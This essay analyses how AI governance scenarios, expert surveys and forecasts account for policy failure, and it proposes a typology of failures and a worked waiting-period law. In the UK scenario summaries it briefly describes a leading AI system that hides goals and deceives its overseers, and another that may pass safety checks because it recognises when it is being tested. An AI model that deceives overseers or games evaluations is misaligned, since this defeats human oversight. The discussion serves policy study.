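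**Augmented Growth** comes closest to governance that works. After several dangerous incidents, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. Most systems are safe, and most workers keep their jobs. But some countries only partly comply with the international rules, compliance is hard to check, and suspicion is growing that certain governments are subverting the rules.

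In **Transformation Economy**, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate the market and employers use AI mainly to replace people. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. The systems are generally safe, so safety governance partly works, but the scenario contains no policy response to mass unemployment. It also covers the state's capacity to act in the most detail of any scenario in the set. Tax revenue from wages falls while welfare spending rises, and Britain depends on foreign technology and has little leverage in negotiations.

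In **Take-Off**, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls access to it. The leading system has hidden goals and deceives its overseers, who dismiss warnings because they are racing China. Governance exists in this scenario but fails. Britain has lost much of its influence.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but their other five scores all differ, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of international cooperation. It is also puzzling that security drops only from 5 to 4 when cooperation drops from 5 to 1, because the Government Office for Science argues elsewhere in the report that no country can guarantee security alone. An official who relied on the scores might conclude that losing the international standards would hardly matter.

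In an annex, the office adds the assumption that neither regulation nor a public backlash has prevented the events described in any of the five scenarios. The set therefore includes no scenario in which a strict policy, such as the slowdown in *AI 2040*, succeeds.

### What happened to the 2023 scenarios

The Government Office for Science prepared its first set of AI scenarios for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, but published it only in April 2025, as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). Each scenario lists turning points in 2025, which readers can now check against what happened.

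In "AI Disappoints", investors abandon AI in 2025 and cause a brief financial crisis. Outside funding for AI companies actually grew by more than 200% that year, according to the Government Office for Science. In the scenario, AI also still struggles with multi-step tasks late in the decade. By February 2026, the best models succeeded about 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours, compared with 4-minute tasks in March 2024. The office replaced the scenario with "Slow Burn", explaining that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint".

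"AI 'Wild West'" has matched events more closely so far. It describes authoritarian states beginning to market capable AI services around the world in 2025. In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and powerful model. The political assumptions of "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" have proved less accurate. In that scenario, governments and leading companies spend the 2020s declaring that they will work together on safety, but the United States has since moved to a "growth-first" policy, and both it and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit.

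Knife Edge also comes closest to describing the failure of a specific policy. A company launches an extremely general AI system, which passes all the agreed safety checks. Experts then begin to doubt that any checks could cover everything the system can do, and suspect that it behaves well because it recognises when someone is testing it. The scenario ends before anyone finds out whether they are right, but if they are, everyone has obeyed the policy and it has not worked, which is the failure Kokotajlo fears most.

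In 2026 the office merged Knife Edge into Take-Off and cut its safety score from 4 to 1. The AI is now definitely dangerous, but the scenario no longer includes the agreed checks. Neither version includes a system that passes the checks and then causes a disaster.

### Two other sets

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which it completed in April 2025. It reduced 25 factors to nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into broad types.

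Its definitions are much more exact than the British ones. One factor is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, set up a binding framework that restricts the most powerful models. But a yes-or-no answer can't represent a framework that governments adopt and later abandon. Another factor is whether safeguards are good enough to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as an attack that kills more than a million people. A "no" could mean that companies never built the safeguards or that the safeguards failed.

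One of the factors that the Centre for Future Generations dropped from its core set was whether a leading company had crossed a danger threshold without the protections that its own policy required. The policy should have forced the company to pause. The centre left this factor out because it expected the event to matter mainly through its effects on other factors, such as the chance of a treaty. Ten months after the centre finished its work, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, so the factor now looks more important.

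*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop that the Canadian government and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. Three variables define the scenarios: how quickly AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. The paper then considers policies as possible responses to each scenario. For example, the response to uncontrollable superintelligence is international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it.

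The table uses the same classification for all the sets. Some labels are debatable, especially for scenarios in which governance is effective against one harm but not another.

| Set | Scenario | Governance | Closest thing to a named policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2026 | Slow Burn | Partly working | Trade controls on AI inputs |
| UK 2026 | Open Frontier | Tried and failing | Western regulations, not specified |
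| UK 2026 | Augmented Growth | Partly working | Shared safety standards |
| UK 2026 | Transformation Economy | Absent for jobs, partly working for safety | None |
| UK 2026 | Take-Off | Tried and failing | Oversight of the leading system |
| UK 2023 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Absent for open-source models | None |
| UK 2023 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Absent for jobs | None |
| UK 2023 | AI "Wild West" | Tried and failing | Law enforcement in general |
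| UK 2023 | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Partly working, outcome unknown | Agreed safety checks |
| UK 2023 | AI Disappoints | Partly working | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | Futures without a binding agreement | Absent internationally | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | Futures with a binding agreement | Working, as far as the definition goes | The agreement |
| CIGI | All five | Absent from the defining variables | Recommended responses |

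None of the ten British scenarios follows a named policy to the point where it fails. Weak governance is a background condition. In Open Frontier, regulators are weak from the start, and no law passes, works for two years and then stops working. As with carbon removal, a world that relied on a policy and lost it can be worse off than one that never had it. No scenario in the set describes, for example, the standards in Augmented Growth collapsing in 2029, after hospitals and banks have trusted AI systems enough to hand them a great deal of work.

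### The case for leaving out policy and probabilities

In 2023 the Government Office for Science called its approach to the AI scenarios "policy off", meaning that they leave out new British policy. The scenarios are for testing policies, so they should not assume them. If a scenario already included a licensing law, an official using it to test one would be comparing the proposal with itself. Leaving out new policy also gives every department the same starting point.

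The office admitted that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. It also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require intervention. Since the 2023 set includes no new British policy, its grim tone is not evidence that policy tends to fail.

The 2026 set adds Augmented Growth for balance, but that scenario still includes some British policy. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so it has presumably signed up to the shared standards. An official who wanted to test a proposal for such standards would find them already in place in the scenario.

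The Government Office for Science argues that when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, neither more data nor more calculation will remove the uncertainty. It also expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another. This makes it technically difficult to assign probabilities, because they add up to one only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Cass-Beggs and da Mota have a more practical reason for leaving probabilities out, which is that they want readers to set likelihood aside for a while and ask of extreme futures, "What if they occurred?"

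These are good reasons not to put a percentage on Take-Off as a whole, but they are weaker for a single policy. Whether a given law is in force on a given date has a clear answer, there is a track record of similar laws, and experts estimate such probabilities in surveys.

Some scenario sets without probabilities also include judgements of likelihood in words. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which counts against Open Frontier. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall in AI progress unlikely. People who use the scenarios make such judgements too. When the UK's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept only the three with advanced AI. It chose them for their relevance, but in practice it gave Slow Burn and Open Frontier no weight.

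### What a policy test leaves out

Suppose an official wants to test a law that requires developers to obtain a licence before they release their most capable models. The Government Office for Science supplies a grid of questions for the official to ask about each scenario: what would make the law easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would consider it a success, who would gain or lose, and what to change now. In the Open Frontier scenario, the official would probably find that the law could fail because it has little effect on Chinese models that people run on their own computers.

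However, the test takes for granted that the law exists. The scenarios give the official no help in judging whether Parliament would pass it, whether ministers would postpone it, or whether the next government would repeal it. The office considers an idea resilient if it works in every scenario, but this means resilient to changes in AI and the wider world. If the law worked in all five scenarios but had a hazard rate of 15% a year, its chance of still being in force after four years would be

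0.85^4 ≈ 52%.

The official also can't learn what would happen if the law collapsed. After three years of licensing, companies might hold a stock of powerful models that regulators had refused to approve. If a new government repealed the law, the companies could release them all at once. The official would miss this danger whether they tested the law in five scenarios where it stays in force or read the same scenarios without the law.

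The 2026 guidance does include an exercise in which officials imagine a shock, which can be the failure of a policy they expected to work. Its example is the problem from Knife Edge, in which agreed checks fail because nobody can test a general AI system in every possible use. Officials then ask whether the shock makes any of the scenarios more likely and which contingency plans would help. They could turn this into a full policy-failure branch, but they would have to supply the date, cause and consequences themselves. The Government Office for Science introduces the exercise as preparation for "low probability, high impact events", but fuel duty, doctors' fees and the EU's delayed AI rules suggest that policies fail more often than that description implies.

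## Expert surveys and conditional forecasts of AI governance

An official testing a licensing law needs separate estimates of the chance that Parliament passes it and of what happens if Parliament does. Several groups have asked experts for judgements about AI governance that resemble these estimates, but the experts often answered a slightly different question, or gave one figure that combines the chance that governments adopt a policy with the chance that it works.

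### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses to a survey on AI between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that CFR emailed its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes, so the sample isn't representative of any wider group. Of the respondents who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. About three-quarters claimed good knowledge of international relations, and 39% claimed good knowledge of AI. Only 237 people completed every section, including the questions on particular policies.

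Everyone placed the world of 2035 on two scales from 0 to 100. The first measured how many actors could build the most advanced AI, from two or three to dozens. The second measured how fragmented international governance was, from all major countries following common, enforced rules to each country having its own competing framework.

Respondents were split on capabilities, with about 46% expecting a few actors to stay in control and 54% expecting capabilities to spread. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60. Age accounts for part of the split, as 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Respondents agreed much more on governance. On a scale where 100 meant full coherence, the median score was 29 and the mean 32, and more than 80% chose a score below 50.

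Two respondents could set the slider at 29 while expecting different outcomes. One might be confident that countries will agree on a few weak rules, while the other might see a 29% chance of a strong worldwide regime and a 71% chance of none. Only the second sees a serious risk of complete failure, so a score of 29 should not be read as a 29% chance of coherent governance. Similarly, the 80% is the share of respondents who lean towards fragmentation, including any who only just do, and not the probability that fragmentation will happen.

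The survey also provides little evidence about whether any one law will work. If the European Union, the United States and China each enforced a strict law of their own, governance would be fully fragmented by CFR's definition, even if all three laws worked as intended. Only 5% of respondents expect domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, but that question covered regulators, courts and civic institutions in many countries at once. A country's courts could fall far behind while its rules on reporting AI accidents worked well.

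CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* asked about one fairly specific policy, a binding treaty on advanced AI with verification, in force by 2035. Respondents rated its likelihood by choosing one of five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely", not by giving a number. A separate question asked how seven events, including a binding treaty, would change their two estimates if they happened within three years. More than 70% said a treaty would make governance more coherent. It is surprising that the rest did not, since the treaty would be binding, but some of them may have expected countries to sign it and then ignore it.

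More than 70% of respondents also said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In its July summary of the results, CFR reported this as a finding that an accident is "the most likely trigger for change". But respondents had only said what an accident would lead to if one happened, and they gave much the same answer about a treaty.

### Questions chosen for how much they would change a forecast

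The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, has worked on choosing better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), its researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. They then named intermediate events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change the estimate. These events make up the tree, each with a new estimate of the chance of extinction.

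The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with written criteria for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely extinction would be if that event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer.

In a simplified version of the calculation, a forecaster puts extinction at 2%. A certain event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise that to 6%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate must fall to 1%, since 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The average change is

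0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 percentage points.

An event that would raise the risk to 52% but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening scores about 0.1 points, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn nothing from it.

The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It resolved 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, while a popular question on restricting computing power resolved 0.13%.

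That low score does not show that restrictions would fail. Suppose the forecaster in the example considers two laws. One has a 50% chance of adoption but would barely change the risk, which would be 1.9% if the law passes and 2.1% if it doesn't. The other has a 5% chance of adoption and would cut the risk to 1%. Both score 0.1 points. A legislator would want to know which kind of law received the score, and could find out from the separate estimates used to calculate it.

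The winning question has a similar limitation because it requires both a disaster and a failed response, so it can't show how much of the extra risk comes from the failure. A second question about the same disaster with an effective response would separate the two effects. The study was also small, and its forecasters made some judgements in a minute or less. McCaslin and colleagues required the events only to signal a change in risk, not to cause it, so even the separate estimates may not show what would happen if a government imposed a policy.

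Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put ten of the questions on a public forecasting platform, where they can stay open until 2100. Metaculus says that professional forecasters and specialists had already evaluated ways of reducing AI risk at a two-day workshop it held in 2023. Conditional questions remain uncommon on prediction markets, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, blames partly on the need to refund every bet when the condition isn't met. AI forecasters can answer any number of conditional questions, and they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary ones. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the specialists Alexander consulted thought they were still behind the top superforecasters.

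### A continuing panel on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it presents in *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's original report presented answers to one question as the chance of a scenario, although the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later describe the state of AI. This mistake is much like reading CFR's slider as a probability. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

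The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of its ninth round of questions, from May and June 2026. The median expert gives a 25% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, or that governments usually regulate how people use a system after its release.

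Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as the forecast event because Anthropic had already released both models. The forecast therefore covers one form of government action, and it does not address whether a restriction would last or reduce harm.

The same round asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimates depend heavily on the pace of AI:

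| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts are conditional only on how capable AI becomes by 2030, so each figure mixes futures in which governments control AI well with futures in which they try and fail. Some panellists said they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before so many people died, so their estimates are already lower to account for laws that don't exist yet. An analyst who took 10% as the risk without regulation, then subtracted the benefit of a new law, would count part of that benefit twice. The same double counting can happen with the Medicare actuaries' blended projection.

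### How one number hides a failed slowdown

Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (December 2026), written on behalf of Macroscopic Ventures, comes closer to addressing whether a slowdown would hold. The organisation commissioned eight forecasters from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, to estimate how long deliberate "pacing" would delay AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The 19% is the chance of a delay of at least a year from any kind of pacing, whether voluntary or required by government.

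For that to happen, somebody has to adopt a slowdown, and it has to work for long enough. The 19% could come from a 25% chance of adoption and a 76% chance of success once adopted, in which case supporters of pacing should concentrate on getting a policy passed. It could also come from a 76% chance of adoption and a 25% chance of success, in which case they are likely to get a policy that doesn't do its job. The remaining 81% includes futures in which nobody slows down and futures in which a policy starts but soon collapses.

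The forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%. Multiplying these by the panel's 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a chance of a two-year delay between about 3% and 15%. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly China would catch up and whether it would agree to a deal.

Combining the delay with a forecast of AI progress hides more of this information. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) state in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's published dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Oscar added the Swift Centre's delays to those dates and found that the median became seven to nine months later. A reader who sees only the new date might plan for about eight extra months. But the median delay is only about four months, so most futures bring less than eight extra months, while a minority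 bring a year or more.

Oscar also gives an example in which the chance that this level of AI has not arrived by the end of 2028 rises from about 20% to about 40% once pacing is taken into account. Suppose that a successful slowdown always prevents its arrival by then, and a failed one has no effect. If *q* is the chance of success,

*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.4,

so *q* is 25%. A safety project that needs until 2029 then has a 40% chance of finishing in time. On the failure branch, which has three times the weight of the success branch, its chance is still only 20%. Somebody who knows only the 40% can't see how badly the project depends on the slowdown.

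Averaging answers can also hide disagreement about a policy. Four of the eight forecasters gave a 25% to 30% chance that government-mandated pacing would cause at least a month's delay, and the other four gave 55% to 70%. A simple average would fall between 40% and 50%, although no forecaster gave a probability in that range.

The surveys and forecasts differ in how much they cover whether a policy is adopted and what happens if it is. The estimates behind *AI 2040* separate these two questions more clearly than most.

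| Exercise | Chance that the policy happens | Outcome if it does |
|---|---|---|
| CFR's governance slider | Mixed into one score | Mixed into the same score |
| CFR's treaty questions | Judged in words | Direction of change on two scales |
| Conditional trees | Probability for each event | Extinction risk with and without the event |
| LEAP, restricted release | 50% by 2030 | Not given |
| LEAP, catastrophe | Mixed into the risk | Mixed into the risk |
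| Swift Centre, one-year delay | Mixed into the 19% | Mixed into the 19% |
| Lifland's estimates for Plan A | 3–15% across five authors | 72% chance of no AI takeover |

### Forecasts of AI progress that were too slow

A policy can also fail because AI advances faster than its designers expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

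| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

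Todd's own two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. The largest error was in research mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The errors run in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated the actual pace at 65% of the scenario's, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now. A law that retrains workers who lose their jobs to AI may therefore have more time than a law on what AI can do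 in a laboratory.

Moving every forecast earlier would also be a mistake. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes in late 2025, and the AI Futures Project has just revised its dates. The project now thinks AI good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, which is sooner than even Kokotajlo expected in August. Adding Todd's correction to forecasts that already include it would make them too early.

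### When the policy has to come first

Some policies are useful only if they take effect before AI models gain a particular capability. A rule that companies must test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons does little good if the first dangerous model is already available to download. Such a rule can fail even if legislators pass it on schedule and every company would have obeyed it.

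Suppose that a law is due at the start of 2028 and forecasters expect a dangerous capability around the start of 2030. Their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The chance that the law comes first then changes as follows:

- Both forecasts are right: 84%
- The law is 16 months late, like the EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems: 63%
- The capability forecast is two years too late: 50%
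- Both errors occur: 25%

An error in the technical forecast therefore raises the chance of failure here more than a delay as long as the EU's would, and the two together turn a fairly safe plan into one that usually fails. A panel asked only when the law would take effect would miss most of that risk.

Oscar's calculation of the seven-to-nine-month shift assumes that government-mandated pacing is equally likely however soon advanced AI arrives, which is probably wrong. In the Swift Centre's panel, the forecasters who gave pacing lower odds tended to expect advanced AI soonest. Rapid progress leaves legislators less time to act, although it may also frighten them into acting faster. Oscar expects the shortage of time to matter more. If he is right, a slowdown is least likely when advanced AI arrives soonest and there is the least time to prepare.

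Forecasters can't correct the law's predicted date by assuming that politics also moves faster than they expect. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) points out that the political predictions in Kokotajlo's scenarios have been less accurate than the technical ones, and that several expected too much change. In *AI 2027*, for instance, China brings its AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. These are only a few examples from one forecaster's work, but they don't support making political dates earlier along with technical ones.

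It would also be a mistake to take the law's date from one group and the capability's date from another. The LEAP panellists gave a 25% chance of a restricted release by 2028 with their own views of AI progress in mind, and might have given a different estimate if they had expected automated research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project does. A panel could instead estimate the chance that a named law will be in force when a named capability arrives, which would make each forecaster account for how one date affects the other.

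## How to define a failed policy in an AI forecast

A panel has to know what would count as a law failing before it can estimate whether the law will be working when a new AI capability arrives. The scenario sets and forecasts described so far differ in how they define failure.

| Case | Policy | Success assumed | How failure entered | Date of failure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | Limits on payment growth | The law holds for 75 years | A second projection relaxes the limits | Phased in, 2028–2042 | Implied, rising from 0 to 1 |
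| UK fuel duty | Planned rises | Central forecast includes them | A separate result with the rate frozen | From 2027 | None |
| IEA | Announced energy policies | Governments carry out most of them | Current Policies leaves them out | None | None |
| CMIP7 climate scenarios | Climate policies in force | Medium keeps them going | High has governments roll them back | Early, no exact year | None |
| Carbon removal | Climate plans that rely on it | It arrives at a known cost | Modellers switch it off | 2050 in the 2019 test | None in 2019; 20% in some 2021 runs |
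| *AI 2040* | US–China slowdown deal | The deal holds | Separate odds that it declines | Within ten years | About 50% |
| UK AI scenarios | AI regulation in general | None in full | Weak governance in the background | None | None |

Four of the seven scenario sets and forecasts give no weight to policy failure, and Medicare's actuaries include theirs in a blended path without stating it separately. Policies also fail at different speeds. In Medicare's second projection, the payment limits are overridden gradually over 14 years, so a forecaster has to decide how far they must loosen before they count as having failed. A treaty to slow AI development could collapse overnight. The date of the collapse would then matter most, because factories keep adding chips until it happens.

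Policies also fail for different reasons. Congress overrides Medicare's limits, carbon removal may never reach the necessary scale, and smugglers broke the chip controls while the US government kept them in force. If a forecast's only category is "the policy fails", it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Six kinds of failure

Failures can be sorted into six kinds by what happens to the policy. A policy succeeds if it avoids all six until the forecast closes, so every future has exactly one of seven outcomes.

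| Kind | Observable sign | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Not adopted | The deadline and a fixed grace period pass, and nobody has to obey the policy | California's governor vetoed SB 1047 |
| Adopted late | The duties start after the deadline but within the grace period | The EU moved its duties for stand-alone high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Weakened | The policy is in force, but its text, scope or licensing is looser than the forecast specified | In January 2026 the United States reopened a path for sales of H200 chips to China |
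| Evaded | The rule stands, and people break it often enough to defeat its purpose | Smugglers brought chips into China |
| Obeyed but ineffective | People follow the rule, and what it was meant to prevent happens anyway | Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad |
| Reversed after working | Authorities repeal, suspend or stop enforcing a policy that people were obeying | Nuclear arms limits between the United States and Russia lasted for decades until a suspension in 2023 |

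The last case comes from arms control because no AI policy described so far has clearly worked and then been repealed. Most are too recent for that. If a government repeals a policy before anyone can test its effect, the forecaster can still record it as reversed but untested.

Smuggling and renting both got around the chip controls, but they are different kinds of failure because only smuggling broke the law. More inspectors might have stopped the smuggling, but stopping the rentals took a new rule.

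Some classifications depend on how the forecaster words the definition. The US diffusion rule was on the books for almost two years, but it counts as not adopted because officials stopped enforcing it before companies had to comply. The EU duties, delayed by 16 months, count as late under a two-year grace period but as not adopted under a one-year period. Either grace period is defensible as long as the forecaster chooses it before the deadline passes.

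### A policy that fails twice

Many policies fail in more than one way. The rule proposed here is to count only the first failure. If the EU's duties start late, in December 2027, and a later parliament repeals them, they count as late, not repealed. Without this rule, a forecaster could put the same future on two branches, and the branch weights would add up to more than one.

If a policy is labeled by its first failure, two laws that both start 16 months late get the same label, even if one then works for 20 years and the other collapses within a year. The forecaster should therefore list any later failures next to the first. It also helps to set a minimum size for a failure, because otherwise a two-week delay would decide the label. The forecaster should date a failure by when it happened, not when it was discovered, which may be years later for smuggling.

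### When progress outruns the policy

A capability surprise occurs when AI gains a named ability earlier than the forecast assumed. Such a surprise can make a rule on testing for biological weapons come too late, even if legislators and companies did everything the forecast expected of them. In that case, the mistake was in the technical forecast, although people will say that the rule failed.

A policy was overtaken if it would have met its aim had AI advanced on the assumed schedule. If it would have failed even then, it was ineffective. The distinction matters for the next law because a government can close a loophole by redrafting, but can deal with unexpectedly fast AI progress only by acting earlier.

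A surprise can easily have a larger effect than a policy. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models how soon AI will outperform top experts at nearly all intellectual work if nobody slows it down. The date depends heavily on how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a gain on a test is a real improvement. It is February 2029 if this skill improves slowly and June 2027 if it improves quickly, a difference of 20 months with no change in policy.

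### Finding where a policy stops giving an answer

A policy that people follow but that has no effect is hard to spot in advance, because everyone involved appears to be doing their part. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, offers one way to look for weak points by examining how independent AI can become before people can no longer get a usable answer from a university's written rules.

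Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and froze the collection on 20 July 2026, before scoring began. Poudyal tests each university against 15 scenarios, in five groups of three steps. In the first step AI helps a person, in the second it takes over a limited task, and in the third it acts with standing authority and little review. In one group, an AI first helps a student follow a lecture, then attends class in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal.

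This gives 75 cases, and each receives a score from 0 to 3 on six points:

- whether the documents recognise the situation
- whether they give somebody the power and the criteria to decide
- whether they agree with one another
- whether they set out steps that a person can follow
- whether they protect the people affected
- whether they provide for review and revision

Poudyal doesn't average the scores, because good principles can't make up for nobody having the authority to decide. A case fails outright if the documents don't recognise the situation, give nobody real authority, offer no procedure or omit a critical protection. The "breakpoint" is the first step at which a university fails within a group, and the "failure signature" is the full list of what is missing.

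The universities had a complete answer in 16 of 25 cases where AI helped a person, 4 of 25 where it took over a task, and none of the 25 where it acted on its own. The most common problem was weak authority, which occurred in 50 cases. In each, the documents named a responsible role but didn't give that person adequate criteria or a process for deciding.

The decline was uneven. For assessed work, Poudyal's totals imply that only two universities had a complete answer on AI-assisted drafting, but four had one on AI that produces the assignment. A ban may be easier to write than a limit on how much help is acceptable. Anyone who stopped at the first breakpoint would miss that the rules worked better at the next step.

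The study measures universities' written rules, though staff may handle a new case well without one. One person also designed the scenarios and did all the scoring. But the method needs only documents, so a forecaster can apply it to a bill before it becomes law. Its two records also suit the rule for policies that fail twice, because the breakpoint identifies the first failure and the signature records the others.

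### A worked example: the waiting period

Many people now want to "pace" AI, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what this means or how it would work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), makes one of the more concrete proposals. It rejects a pause but offers "an early outline" of US legislation, including a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI.

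*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which the limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could later make the wait much longer.

A forecaster has to settle several points before asking whether this will fail.

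This example counts only a federal law and leaves state laws to a separate question, because a state might adopt a waiting period first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

A rule that delays internal deployment for a set number of days after training has no clear start date, because developers often keep training a model after they have begun to use it. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests counting the days from when the company files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor.

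If only significantly improved models have to wait, a company could avoid the wait by making ten small improvements, none of them significant by itself. annawang's version compares each model with the last one that completed its wait, so the small improvements add up.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes limits on a developer's own use of a new model from limits that also cover outside users. If the law covered only the developer, a rival could rent the model on its first day and use it for the same research. Amodei's wording appears to cover both.

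With those choices made, the success condition has four parts. The dates and thresholds are illustrative.

1. By 31 December 2027, a federal law imposes a wait of at least 60 days, counted from the filing of the hash.
2. The companies it covers comply.
3. The wait delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by at least three months.
4. The law stays in force, at full strength, until 31 December 2030.

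The grace period is one year, because a longer one would make little sense for a technology that changes this fast. Each kind of failure then has its own resolution criterion:

| Kind | Resolution criterion | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Not adopted | No federal waiting period of any length has taken effect by 31 December 2028 | Yes |
| Adopted late | One takes effect during 2028 | Yes |
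| Weakened | The wait starts on time but is shorter than 60 days, later falls below 60 days, or no longer covers one of the five largest developers | Mostly, though an agency might keep exemptions confidential |
| Evaded | A court, the agency or a licensed auditor finds that a company knowingly used a model in banned research during its wait | Only if somebody with inside access finds out and publishes it |
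| Obeyed but ineffective | Auditors confirm compliance, but a panel chosen in advance estimates at the end of 2028 that the delay is under three months | No, because the panel has to imagine a world without the wait |
| Reversed after working | Congress repeals the wait, a court strikes it down or the agency stops enforcing it before the end of 2030 | Yes for a repeal or ruling, but not always for a quiet end to enforcement |

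The text of the law and its effective date settle the first two rows. For the others, useful evidence includes the auditor's record of hashes, the date each model first took part in research, court rulings and the agency's list of exemptions. Evidence published up to a year after the question closes should count, since a breach may take that long to become public.

### What Anthropic's own wait would count as

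Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes its promise that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that safety and security teams can still use the model during that time.

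BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure. Under the criteria above, the 14-day promise doesn't count as adoption, because it binds one company and isn't a law. If Congress wrote the 14 days into law, the policy would count as weakened from the start.

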